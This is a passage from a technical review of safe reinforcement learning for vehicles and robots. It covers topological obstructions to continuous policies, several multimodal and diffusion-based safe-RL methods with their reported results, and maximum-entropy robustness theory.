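Zou and colleagues describe their work as the first to identify this mechanism. That may be right within safe reinforcement learning, but control theorists already knew the core of it. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane and Bisoffi, 2021) calls it a well-known topological obstruction. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* illustrates it with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of a barrier and must at some position switch from going left to going right. The underlying theorem, due to Milnor, is that the set of starting points from which a smooth system settles at a target must have the same topology as empty space, with no holes.

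Milnor's older theorem is also broader in one respect. It covers a drone flying around either a tall pole or a floating ball, whereas the infeasibility theorem of Zou and colleagues covers only the pole. They test only loops, and in three dimensions a loop around a ball can slip over the top.

### Training a policy that can jump

Zou and colleagues propose an algorithm, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), to learn a discontinuous policy. Its network outputs a mixture of two Gaussians, and the vehicle executes the mean of the Gaussian with the larger weight.

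This lets the action jump even though every output of the network varies smoothly. For example, when the vehicle is one centimetre to the right of the centre line, the weights might be 0.51 for right and 0.49 for left, so it steers +1. One centimetre to the left of the line, the weights swap and it steers −1.

A single curve could approximate the jump if its centre moved sharply from one side to the other as the input changes, but this would bring back the thin band of crashes. MUPO discourages this with spectral normalization, which caps how fast a network's output can change with its input. The policy can then change sides quickly only by switching between curves.

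The training target is the maximum-entropy distribution exp(Q/α)/Z, and the loss combines both directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

loss = KL(policy ‖ target) + λ KL(target ‖ policy).

The forward term, weighted by λ, discourages both curves from settling on the same side. It needs samples from the target, which MUPO draws by moving random actions up the critic's slope while adding noise. λ falls from 1 to 0, so reverse KL alone does the final refinement.

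MUPO encourages safe behaviour by subtracting a large constant from the reward whenever the vehicle breaks a limit, but this does not prove that the trained policy is safe. The theorems show that continuous policies fail in certain layouts, but they do not show that a particular discontinuous policy succeeds.

### The centimetre that random tests missed

Zou and colleagues tested MUPO on two simulated driving tasks. In Bypass, the vehicle must go around a stationary obstacle in its path and then return to that path. In Encounter, another car approaches from the left at constant speed, and the vehicle must avoid it while keeping to its own line, so it decides only how hard to accelerate or brake. They compared MUPO with two algorithms that produce continuous policies: soft actor-critic and DSAC, a variant whose critic learns a distribution of returns instead of an average.

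With random starts, MUPO and DSAC both met the safety limits and reached the same high average return, ahead of soft actor-critic. They differed when Zou and colleagues started the Bypass vehicle at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres from the centre line. MUPO's steering switched abruptly from one side to the other, while DSAC's changed gradually and passed through commands that broke the safety limit. In Encounter, MUPO's acceleration jumped similarly as the starting position along the road varied.

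The unsafe starts formed a sliver less than a centimetre wide, which Zou and colleagues suggest is why earlier studies had not noticed the problem. In an invented but plausible example, starts are spread evenly over four metres and the sliver is one centimetre wide. A random start then has a 1 in 400 chance of falling inside the sliver, and a test of 100 random starts has a 78% chance of missing it completely.

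This sliver lies near the centre line, where a vehicle that tracks its lane well will usually be. Random starts can therefore understate how often a competent driver would meet the problem.

The team also ran a Geekplus M200 mobile robot at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle, with a required clearance of 0.10 metres. Under the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but collided when it started in the centre. Under MUPO's policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. These runs demonstrate the failure on hardware but do not measure how often it would occur.

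### A jump does not require chance

MUPO's vehicle has exactly one action in each state, so its executed policy is deterministic and not multimodal. The theorems give a reason to let a policy change abruptly from one state to the next, but not to choose actions at random within a state.

The theorems can also apply to policies that choose actions at random. If a Gaussian, diffusion or flow policy, a = f(s, z), is continuous in the state, then fixing every noise draw *z* of a run in advance gives a continuous policy that varies with time, and the loop of vehicles behaves as before. So for every sequence of draws, the policy fails from some start. That start can differ between sequences, which may spread a small risk over a wide area instead of concentrating it in a narrow region. Zou and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the result follows from their proof.

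A policy that samples one curve from a mixture can be safe where no continuous policy can, because its choice between curves is discontinuous. With a fixed draw of 0.505, for example, the vehicle goes right wherever the weight on the right-hand curve exceeds 0.505 and left elsewhere. But if the policy draws again at every step, the vehicle may change sides on the way.

Finding the most probable action takes little computation for a mixture of two curves. Zou and colleagues note that diffusion models can represent more complicated distributions but usually need a lot of computation to find their most probable action, so MUPO's rule does not transfer to them easily.

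### What the proof assumes

"Infeasible" covers both crashing and failing to arrive. A vehicle that can brake has a continuous policy that never crashes, which is to stay where it is. The obstruction threatens safety directly only when the vehicle cannot stop in time.

If the vehicle can stop, the obstruction tends to show up as a stall. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) cites a result that, for robots moving among round obstacles, continuous feedback that does not change with time creates at least one saddle point per obstacle. At a saddle point the commanded motion is zero, and nearby the robot moves toward the point along some directions and away from it along others. From most starting points the robot passes the saddle point, but from a few it heads straight into it and stalls.

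The obstacle must also be stationary. In Zou and colleagues' proof, the forbidden region is the same at every moment, so it forms a column of unlimited height in a diagram with time as the vertical axis. If the obstacle moves away before the deadline, the column has a top and the loop can pass over it. The vehicles can then wait for the obstacle to leave before driving on, so a continuous policy may be enough.

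Even without obstacles, a controller may still have to switch abruptly between actions. Sontag's example is a shopping cart that must reach a fixed position and heading on an empty floor. The cart cannot slide sideways, so it has to turn first, and at some point in the space of positions and headings the controller must switch between turning clockwise and anticlockwise. Brockett's condition detects such cases. If the available controls cannot produce every small velocity near the target, no continuous feedback brings the system to rest there. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives similar conditions for control barrier functions, which many safety filters use to keep a system within its limits. Adding a filter to a policy therefore does not guarantee that it avoids the obstruction.

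### Sensor noise at the switching point

Zou and colleagues assume that the policy receives the exact state. With a continuous policy, a small sensor error changes the action only slightly. Where a policy has a jump, the same error can change the action substantially. If the vehicle is just left of the centre line and the sensor reports it just to the right, it steers right, back towards the centre. Repeated errors of this kind make it alternate between the two sides, which control engineers call chattering.

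de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, show the result in simulation. Their vehicle moves forward at constant speed along a road 3 units wide and chooses among five steering commands. They trained it with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each command and takes the highest. It learned to go left from the left and right from the right, with no mixture at all, since picking the best item from a list already allows a jump. With measurement noise of 0.1, the vehicle cleared the obstacle from starts 0.15 to either side but hit it from the centre.

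MUPO's executed policy has the same kind of switching point. Its success at starts one centimetre from the centre is weak evidence of how it would perform on a vehicle whose position sensor is off by ten centimetres.

Sontag describes a common remedy, in which the vehicle keeps to its chosen direction for a minimum time, even if that direction may be wrong, until it is clearly on one side. Suppose that the sensor error is at most 0.1 metres and the vehicle moves sideways at 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the vehicle starts 0.1 metres to the right, but the sensor places it on the left, so it steers left. It has to travel 0.2 metres before every reading will place it on the left, so it should hold its course for at least 0.2 seconds, and the obstacle must be far enough away to allow this.

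### What memory and planning change

To hold a course, the policy must remember its choice. *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization* (Belabbas and Ko, 2024) proves that a controller whose memory changes smoothly can bring a system to a chosen resting point from every starting state only if the state space is contractible. A plane with an obstacle removed is not contractible, so replacing a feedforward network with a smooth recurrent one would not be enough. The memory has to be able to hold a discrete value, such as "left" or "right".

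HyRL, the hysteresis method of de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, divides the road into two regions that overlap around the centre line and trains a separate policy for each. It stores which policy is active and switches only when the vehicle leaves that policy's region. Within the overlap, either side is acceptable, so the vehicle keeps to the side it has already chosen. A sensor error cannot reverse this choice as long as the overlap is wider than the error. In the test that DQN had failed, the overlap was at least 0.11 for noise of 0.1, and the vehicle passed the obstacle from every start shown.

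The follow-up, *MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024), used fields of eight and ten obstacles and a vehicle that can stop. Without noise, a continuous policy trained by PPO got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starting points, as expected from the saddle-point result. With noise, it got stuck from many. The hysteresis version reached the target from every starting point in all four noise settings, though its paths were slightly longer when there was no noise. The noise changed sign at every sampling interval, which is nearly the worst pattern for a policy at its switching point. Ordinary sensor noise would probably let the vehicle drift clear more often.

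MultiHyRL also sets its stored variable at random at the start of each run, so two vehicles with almost the same start may pass on opposite sides. The policy therefore looks multimodal to an observer who sees only the vehicles' positions. However, the protection comes from remembering the choice, so always starting with "left" would work just as well.

*Topological complexity of motion planning* proves that even a planner that chooses the whole route in advance can vary that route continuously with the start and goal only if the space of positions is contractible. The paper also defines a measure of how much discontinuity a space requires, which is the smallest number of overlapping groups that cover all start-goal pairs, where each group has its own continuous rule for choosing a route.

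For a ring road around one obstacle, the minimum number of continuous rules is two. "Take the shorter way" works unless the start and goal are exactly opposite each other, and "go anticlockwise" covers those pairs. *Configuration Spaces and Robot Motion Planning Algorithms* (2017) shows that this number does not change when the space is continuously deformed, so two rules also suffice for a whole plane with one obstacle. A vehicle that plans once and keeps to its route chooses between the rules only once, so a sensor error can change which side it takes but cannot make it switch sides partway.

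## How are safety limits built into a policy with several modes?

MUPO discourages unsafe behaviour by subtracting a constant from the reward, so the designer has to guess how large the constant should be. Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a separate cost at each step alongside the reward, for example 1 if the vehicle is touching the obstacle and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the reward subject to a limit on the cost, which can apply on average across runs or at every step of every run.

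### A limit on the average run

The average-cost version of the problem is

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where γ is the discount, *c* is the cost and *d* is the budget. On Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, runs last 1,000 steps and researchers often set the budget at 25 unsafe steps per run, without discounting. A policy that is perfectly safe in 95 runs out of 100 and unsafe for 500 steps in each of the other five has an average cost of exactly 25, so it meets the limit.

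A limit on average cost can even create an unsafe mode. Suppose a clean pass gives a reward of 10, while scraping past the obstacle gives a reward of 20 and has a cost of 1. If the budget is 0.05 per run, the best policy scrapes past in 5% of runs, which uses the whole budget and raises the average reward from 10 to 10.5. Without a budget, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but here the optimal policy has to randomise between the clean pass and the scrape that the limit was meant to discourage.

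The usual training method, called primal-dual or Lagrangian, maximises reward minus a multiplier λ times the cost above the budget. It raises λ when the measured cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under.

### A limit at every step

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use the stricter kind of limit. A function h(s) is positive when the state *s* breaks a safety rule, and the policy must keep h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step. To turn this into something a critic can learn, they use the worst-case safety value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory:

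V_h(s) = min over policies of max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ).

This is the worst violation on the path ahead if the agent does its best to avoid one. Because it takes a maximum instead of a sum, 999 safe steps cannot compensate for one unsafe step. The matching value for an action *a* that leads to the state s′ is

Q_h(s, a) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

The feasible action set contains every action with Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0. After any of these actions, the agent can still stay safe forever. If V_h(s) is positive, the set is empty and the agent can no longer avoid a violation.

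This set can split into pieces as the danger gets closer. Suppose a vehicle on the centre line moves forward at a fixed speed and can shift up to 0.4 metres sideways per step. An obstacle ahead extends 0.5 metres to each side of the line. Let *h* be 0.5 minus the vehicle's distance from the line in metres when it is level with the obstacle, and −1 everywhere else.

| Steps until level with the obstacle | Q_h for a sideways shift of x | Feasible shifts (metres) | V_h |
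|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.3 − \|x\| | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 − \|x\| | −0.4 to −0.1, and 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 − \|x\| | none | 0.1 |

Three steps from the obstacle, the vehicle can still drive straight on and swerve later. At two steps, driving straight on would avoid a collision for the moment but make a later one unavoidable, so the safe shifts form two separate pieces.

A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as a uniform distribution over both pieces puts 29% of its samples in the gap between them. A Gaussian centred on the right-hand piece, at 0.25, puts about 7% there if its standard deviation is 0.1, and about 0.1% if it is 0.05. A narrow Gaussian can therefore be almost completely safe here. Li and colleagues object that such a policy tends to settle on whichever good option it finds early in training, even if a better one exists elsewhere.

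### Seeking reward or limiting the damage

Safe Score Matching trains a diffusion policy with two critics, Q_r for reward and Q_h for safety. The safety critic learns by regression towards

(1 − γ_h) h(s) + γ_h max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

The discount γ_h ensures that repeated updates converge to a single answer, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ_h approaches 1. The drone and aircraft tasks use γ_h = 0.999.

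Computing V_h exactly would mean searching every possible action for the lowest Q_h. The algorithm instead draws one action from the policy, makes seven noisy copies of it, and takes the lowest Q_h among the eight. This search can miss a safe action, so for a given critic it can overstate the risk but never understate it. However, the critic learns from these same estimates, so Li and colleagues do not claim that the learned critic also avoids understating risk.

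The sign of the estimate acts as a gate. If V_h(s) ≤ 0, the policy should seek reward among the feasible actions, and otherwise it should keep the coming violation as small as possible. With an entropy bonus, the best action distribution is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(α Q_r(s, a)) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise, when the state is feasible;

π(a|s) ∝ exp(−β Q_h(s, a)) when it is not.

Here α and β set how strongly the policy favours the best actions. In the feasible case, the policy follows the maximum-entropy formula with unsafe actions removed. It can have several modes because the reward has several peaks, the feasible set is split into separate regions, or both.

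Suppose the reward in the example favours driving straight, with αQ_r = −10|x|. Two steps from the obstacle, the distribution is zero between −0.1 and 0.1 and highest at those two edges, with 41% of actions falling within five centimetres of an edge. One step from the obstacle, a collision is certain. With β = 5, the value used on the drone and aircraft tasks, a full swerve to either side is 7.4 times as likely as driving straight. The full swerve reduces the overlap with the obstacle from 50 centimetres to 10.

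To train the diffusion network, Li and colleagues adapt Q-score matching, which fits the network to the slope of the log-probability. The target slope is

α ∇ₐQ_r(s, a) for a feasible action in a feasible state, and

−β ∇ₐQ_h(s, a) in an infeasible state.

The distribution is zero for infeasible actions in feasible states and has no slope there. On the drone and aircraft tasks, the code pushes such actions towards lower predicted danger. The method also inherits a flaw from Q-score matching, which evaluates the critic's slope at partly denoised actions, where the formula is not exact.

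Even with perfect critics, a trained policy that uses both pieces would still sample some actions from the gap between them, because its output varies continuously with the noise.

An earlier diffusion method, FISOR (2024), makes the same split between reward and recovery but learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Li and colleagues describe FISOR as imitating the recorded actions with weights that depend on whether the state is feasible. It estimates V_h by fitting a value close to the lowest Q_h among recorded actions, without searching for new ones. Safe Score Matching collects its own experience, so it can discover actions that were never recorded, but the agent must make its early mistakes in the environment.

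### What Safe Score Matching achieved

Li and colleagues compared the methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks that reward a simulated robot for moving forward but set a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the robot exceeds the limit. CAL and ALGD train policies to keep the average cost at or below 25, while RAC and RESPO use reachability values with Gaussian policies. The table gives means over five training runs.

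| Method | Policy | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | Diffusion | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | Gaussian | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| CAL | Gaussian | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | Diffusion | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RAC | Gaussian | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |

The gap in cost is partly due to different goals. CAL and ALGD are designed to keep cost within a limit of 25, not near zero. RESPO is a fairer comparison because, like Safe Score Matching, it is designed to avoid all violations, and its cost was higher even after ten times as many training steps. RAC's average combines two kinds of outcome. On HalfCheetah, two of its five runs ended with policies that broke the speed limit at almost every step. On Swimmer, RAC and ALGD earned more reward than Safe Score Matching while staying within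 the cost limit of 25.

The speed-limit tasks are probably a weak test of whether several modes help. A robot can usually obey a speed limit by slowing down, so there is little reason to expect the feasible actions to split into separate regions. For these two tasks, Li and colleagues also replaced the slope target described above with an estimate of the noise to remove, averaged over many sampled actions. The low costs therefore support the gate and the worst-case value more than the slope target.

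The policy also reached low costs only after acting unsafely early in training. Cost peaked within the first 100,000 of a million steps and stayed low afterwards. A limit on every step is meant to hold for the trained policy and does not protect the robot during training.

Safe Score Matching had the lowest tracking error with a planar drone (Quad2D), the lowest final error with a three-dimensional drone (Quad3D), and the highest success rate at stabilising a simulated F-16. Li and colleagues also had each method label starting states as safe or unsafe, then checked each label by running the method from that state. On Quad3D and F-16, Safe Score Matching had the highest precision (the share of states labelled safe that were safe). On Quad2D, it labelled the fewest states safe, and RESPO had higher precision and coverage. The planar drone follows a circle that repeatedly approaches the edge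 of its permitted altitude band, so small errors in the safety critic matter more on this task.

A separate test on Quad3D shows how the trained policy's behaviour can differ from the limit in the formula. With the standard eight candidate actions, 2.2% of 500 runs broke a safety limit. With 32 candidates, none did, but the final tracking error rose from 0.32 to 0.45. When the noisy copies were closer to the original action, however, going from eight candidates to 16 raised the share of unsafe runs from 1.6% to 2.8%.

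### Does the diffusion policy itself help?

Safe Score Matching differs from the Gaussian methods in both its policy and its treatment of safety. To separate the two, Li and colleagues compared a diffusion policy trained with Q-score matching and a Gaussian policy trained with soft actor-critic under the same average-cost limit. In the task, a simulated car drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards.

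| Policy | Budget | Reward | Cost | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 5 | 36.3 | 1.6 | 18.7 |
| Gaussian | 5 | 30.9 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| Diffusion | 0 | 36.3 | 1.3 | 18.9 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 14.7 |

Safe Score Matching, which uses neither the worst-case value nor the gate, scored 36.1 on the same task with a cost of 1.0. Most of the improvement over the Gaussian policy on this task therefore appeared without either.

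The comparison does not show that having several modes caused the improvement, because the two versions also used different training algorithms and Li and colleagues did not count the modes in either policy. They tested both versions on only one task, with a fixed layout. Tuning can matter as much as the form of the policy. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) report that the reward of soft actor-critic with a cost limit fell to almost zero on a similar task when they raised one learning rate.

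More direct evidence of two modes comes from another planar-drone task, where the drone has to fly around obstacles to reach a goal. From almost the same starting position, the policy trained with Safe Score Matching sometimes passed on the left and sometimes on the right. This shows the method can keep both routes, but not that keeping both made the drone safer.

### A penalty that curves upwards

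ALGD, which stands for Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion, keeps the average-cost limit and changes the penalty. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, start from the standard penalised score

L(s, a) = −Q(s, a) + λ(Q_c(s, a) − d),

where Q_c is the predicted future cost. A diffusion policy can sample actions with probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where *T* is a temperature. However, early in training λ is small and the cost critic is inaccurate, so the policy keeps sampling actions with high reward and high cost. As λ then rises and falls, the whole action distribution shifts with it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a more expressive policy alone does not fix the instability and can amplify it.

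They replace the penalty with

([λ + ρ(Q_c − d)]₊² − λ²)/(2ρ),

where [·]₊ means that negative values become zero, and ρ sets the curvature. With λ = 0 and ρ = 1, an action that exceeds the budget by 2 has a penalty of 2, and one that exceeds it by 4 has a penalty of 8. The standard penalty would be zero for both. The curved penalty therefore pushes the policy away from costly actions before λ has had time to grow.

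When λ is above zero, this change generally alters the relative probabilities of actions, because the two penalties are equal only for actions whose predicted cost is exactly on budget. The formula therefore does not fully support Cheng and colleagues' claim that the optimal action distribution stays the same once λ reaches its best value.

ALGD averages six cost critics and estimates each denoising direction from six sampled actions. Cheng and colleagues report that it met the safety limit on every task in their experiments. Li, who is also an author of the ALGD paper, and colleagues reran it on a different version of HalfCheetah. The mean cost was within the budget of 25 at the first three checkpoints (23.9, 16.1 and 19.3) but was 42.0 at the end. Simsir and colleagues found that the released code includes an extra loss term that the paper does not describe. When they removed it, the method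 no longer learned anything useful.

### An early warning in the reward

Simsir and colleagues built RADPO to warn the agent before a violation happens. Its safety critic estimates

V_reach(s) = E[γ_c^τ],

where τ is the number of steps until the first unsafe one, and the value is zero if there is none. They set γ_c to 0.9, so a certain violation three steps ahead scores 0.73 and one twenty steps ahead scores 0.12. A 50% chance of a violation in three steps scores 0.36, about the same as a certain violation in ten. The number therefore mixes how likely danger is with how soon it will come.

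RADPO subtracts this warning from the reward:

r̃ = r − βλ V_reach(s′).

The method raises the penalty weight λ when the average safety cost of recent runs exceeds the budget and lowers it when the average falls below, so the limit applies to the average cost over runs. The policy then learns by regression weighted by the reward critic, using 32 sampled actions per state. Safety costs affect the policy only through that critic.

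Simsir and colleagues tested ten tasks with six training runs each and a budget of 25. RADPO had higher average reward and lower average cost than every baseline on the two circle-driving tasks, and the highest reward on both goal-seeking tasks. Other methods did better on two of the six speed-limit tasks. Simsir and colleagues also tested moving the safety penalty from the reward into the weights on the sampled actions. Reward then collapsed on the car's goal-seeking task before partly recovering, and dropped permanently on one of the circle-driving tasks.

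RADPO's safety critic learns from stored experience, much of which comes from earlier versions of the policy, so it partly predicts the danger of behaviour the agent has already abandoned. Simsir and colleagues accept this in exchange for more data, and they describe the critic's value as a learning signal rather than a safety certificate.

### Optimising the worst tenth

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2025) learns entirely from recorded data and has no separate cost or budget. Its critic predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action, and the policy maximises the average of the worst 10%, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose a wide detour always earns 10, while a narrow gap earns 15 but has a 5% chance of a crash, which scores −60. The gap has the higher average, 11.25, but its worst 10% of outcomes are half crashes and half successful passes, which average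 −22.5, so CVaR favours the detour.

The training loss is

loss = imitation loss − η E[CVaR(s, a)],

where η balances the two terms. The imitation term matters because the critic has no evidence about actions that are missing from the recordings and may rate them far too highly. Some earlier methods, like EXPO, add a small correction to an action drawn from an imitation policy. Fukazawa and colleagues show that this can leave the range of recorded actions whenever the original action lies near its edge. RAMAC instead trains the diffusion policy on both terms together, which requires differentiating through the denoising chain.

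According to the plain-language summary of *RAMAC*, the diffusion version improved results in the worst 10% of trials on simulated walking and running tasks with rare, severe penalties. It kept average performance strong and produced fewer unsupported actions than other risk-averse methods.

The formula has a weakness specific to policies with several modes. It computes CVaR for each action and then averages over the actions the policy might draw. Suppose a policy has a good mode that always earns 10 and a bad mode, chosen 5% of the time, that always earns −100. The objective gives this policy 4.5, but the worst tenth of its outcomes averages −45. Training on this objective still discourages the bad mode, but much less strongly than optimizing the CVaR of all the policy's outcomes would.

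### When the safety critic is wrong

All four methods depend on learned predictions of future danger or loss, and none comes with a measured bound on the error. In the two-piece example, suppose the safety critic is too optimistic by 0.05, so it computes 0.05 − |x| where the correct value is 0.1 − |x|. Safe Score Matching would then allow shifts between 0.05 and 0.1 metres on each side, all of which lead to a collision. Although the formula gives zero probability to actions that the critic predicts are unsafe, about 41% of actions would fall in those two strips, because the reward favours driving straight.

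Li and colleagues prove that a safety margin can prevent this. If the critic's error is never more than ε, requiring a value of at most −ε, rather than at most 0, keeps unsafe states and actions out of the reward-seeking branch. But nobody knows ε for a trained critic, and their experiments use no margin. A very cautious margin can also leave the policy few actions to choose from. In the example, a margin of 0.3 would rule out everything except a full swerve to one side. Their analysis also assumes that each action has a single, predictable result, and they tested the method only in simulation.

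In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, on several tasks learned from recordings, learned predictors' cost estimates for planned paths had a low and unstable correlation with the true costs. These predictors estimated costs from half-denoised paths, which is harder than estimating them from finished actions, so the result does not measure the error in Safe Score Matching. Chen and colleagues avoided the cost predictor by training a diffusion planner on recorded paths labelled with their costs, then using it to generate paths for a given cost budget. The planner met the average-cost limit on 36 of 38 tasks.

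Averaging several critics, as ALGD and RADPO do, reduces random errors but not errors that all the critics share. On the speed-limit tasks, Li and colleagues executed one sampled action per step without checking it against the safety critic. A run-time filter using that critic could catch actions the policy accidentally samples from the gap, but it would let through any action the critic wrongly rates as safe.

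## Does keeping several actions open protect against change?

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a building by four routes, and one of them becomes blocked after training. The robot can detect the blockage only by driving up to it, a failed attempt does no lasting harm, and the other three routes always work. Does choosing the route at random help?

If one of four routes is blocked at random, choosing a route at random makes no difference to the first attempt. A robot that always takes the same route succeeds 75% of the time, and so does a robot that gives each route a 25% chance. Random choice helps if an adversary who knows the policy, but not the next random draw, decides which route to block. The adversary blocks the route that the fixed policy always takes, so that policy always fails, while the uniform policy still succeeds 75% of the time. Random choice also helps when the robot can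 try again. With three independent attempts, the uniform policy fails only if it picks the blocked route every time, which happens one time in 64.

| Policy | Random block, 1 try | Random block, 3 tries | Adversary, 1 try | Adversary, 3 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% on one route, 10% on each of the others | 75% | 91% | 30% | 66% |
| 25% on each route | 75% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
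| Fixed order, never repeating a failed route | 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The benefit therefore depends on whether the robot faces an adversary or can retry. The policy in the second row has four modes, but an adversary can still make its first attempt fail most of the time. The policy in the last row is deterministic and never needs more than two attempts. So a robot that remembers its failures gains from random choice only when an adversary threatens its first attempt. Retrying also requires the robot to survive its first failure, which a car may not do if it detects an obstacle only by hitting it.

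### Changing the reward

Most theory on this question concerns entropy. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine imagine an adversary who changes the reward function after seeing the policy. They prove that the return under the worst change equals the maximum-entropy objective, here with α = 1:

min over r̃ of E[Σₜ r̃(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ))].

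Here *r* is the reward used in training, r̃ is the adversary's replacement and H is the entropy of the policy's actions in each state. The adversary may choose any r̃ that satisfies

E[Σₜ log ∫ exp(r(sₜ, a) − r̃(sₜ, a)) da] ≤ ε.

The integral runs over all actions in a state, and the average covers the states the policy visits. The adversary's budget is ε, and the exponential makes large cuts in reward count heavily against it.

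Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that measures the budget from the unchanged reward. For a single decision among A actions, it is

worst-case return = E[r] + α(H(π) − log A) − ε.

Suppose each of the robot's four routes earns 1 and α = 1. Removing the reward from one route uses a budget of log((e + 3)/4), or about 0.36. For that budget, the formula guarantees the uniform policy at least 0.64, and the policy actually earns 0.75 when one route is blocked. The fixed policy is guaranteed only −0.74, although it would earn 0 if its route were blocked. Its guarantee is so low because the theorem's adversary can also raise the reward on routes the robot never takes, which leaves more budget for lowering the reward on the route it does take.

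### Changing the world

A blocked road changes the dynamics, which are the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of the next state s′ after an action. For these changes, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound, and the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄(s, a, s′) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a).

T is the number of steps in a run, and H(s′|s, a) measures how unpredictable the next state is. The logarithm penalises low rewards heavily, while the second term favours states where the outcome is already uncertain, which an adversary finds harder to exploit. If J(π; p, r) is the maximum-entropy objective for policy π under dynamics *p* and reward *r*, then

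min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + log T).

The adversary may choose any dynamics p̃ that satisfy

E[Σₜ log ∬ p(s′|sₜ, a)/p̃(s′|sₜ, a) da ds′] ≤ ε.

The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward. It expresses the return in the changed world as an average over runs in the training world, with each run weighted by how much more or less likely it is in the changed world. Taking the logarithm turns those weights into sums of log p̃ − log p, which act like extra rewards. The argument for changed rewards then applies. Moving the logarithm inside the average can only lower the result, so this step gives a lower bound. A corollary extends the bound to ordinary return, without the entropy bonus.

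A lemma connects the budget to the policy's entropy. For discrete actions,

ε = T · E[H(p̃) + H(π)] ≥ T · E[H(π)],

where H(p̃) is the entropy of the next state under the adversary's dynamics. A policy that averages half a nat per step over 100 steps therefore has a budget of at least 50. Because the limit applies to the average, the adversary can spend most of the budget on large changes in a few states.

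### Limits of the guarantee

Eysenbach and Levine stress that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on. Training on r̄ gives a guarantee about *r*, so training on *r*, as almost everyone does, gives a guarantee about some other reward. If the dynamics are equally unpredictable everywhere, inverting the formula gives an other reward proportional to exp(T·r). In a run of T = 100 steps, raising the training reward by 0.1 multiplies the other reward by about 22,000. The guarantee then mostly concerns the steps with the highest rewards.

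They also find that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient. However, their appendix shows that, for a fixed reward function, raising the coefficient α shrinks the set of changed rewards that the theorem covers. Ashlag and colleagues prove the opposite for a related bonus and suggest that their result also holds for action entropy. The results differ because Ashlag and colleagues subtract α log A, so that a budget of zero means no change.

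The dynamics theorem does not cover a solid wall that blocks movements that were possible in training. For those movements, p̃ is zero where *p* is not, so the ratio p/p̃ is infinite and no finite budget allows the change. Eysenbach and Levine note a similar problem in their worked example, where the adversary pushes the next state sideways by a distance β. The budget required grows as β²/2, but it becomes infinite unless the adversary also adds noise. The theorem also requires positive rewards, which excludes tasks that give no reward until the agent reaches a goal.

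Ashlag and colleagues prove that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can always equal the loss from the worst change in the dynamics. If the reward is zero everywhere, no change in the dynamics can affect the return, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy.

None of these results takes the number of modes into account. In the earlier steering example, two narrow curves at −1 and +1 have an entropy of −0.19 nats. A single curve at +1 with twice the width has the same entropy, so the lemma gives both policies the same minimum budget. If something blocks the right-hand side, the single-curve policy almost always fails, while the two-curve policy still succeeds half the time.

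### The blocked puck

The best-known experiment in the paper uses a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. Eysenbach and Levine trained soft actor-critic with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, then ran the same code with 0.00001 to represent ordinary reinforcement learning. After training, they placed three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, across the middle of the direct path. In 100 test runs of 100 steps each, all from the same start, the maximum-entropy policy often pushed the puck around the blocks, while the ordinary policy almost always hit them.

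Because the code was otherwise identical, the entropy bonus is the likely cause. But soft actor-critic's usual Gaussian policy has only one mode, so the many routes probably came from small random variations in its actions that added up over the run, rather than from a choice between left and right in any single state.

Other tests in the paper changed different things:

- **A displaced puck.** Twenty steps into a run, something moved the puck in a random direction. Of several entropy coefficients, only the largest gave a policy that coped with the bigger displacements.
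- **A peg and a hole.** A search algorithm looked for the most harmful shift in the hole's position. Both policies succeeded nearly 100% of the time against small shifts, only the maximum-entropy policy coped with shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones.
- **Changed masses.** With a large coefficient, maximum-entropy training was at least competitive with two methods that train against an explicit adversary. When one of those methods received larger networks, it did best on a hopping robot with large mass changes.
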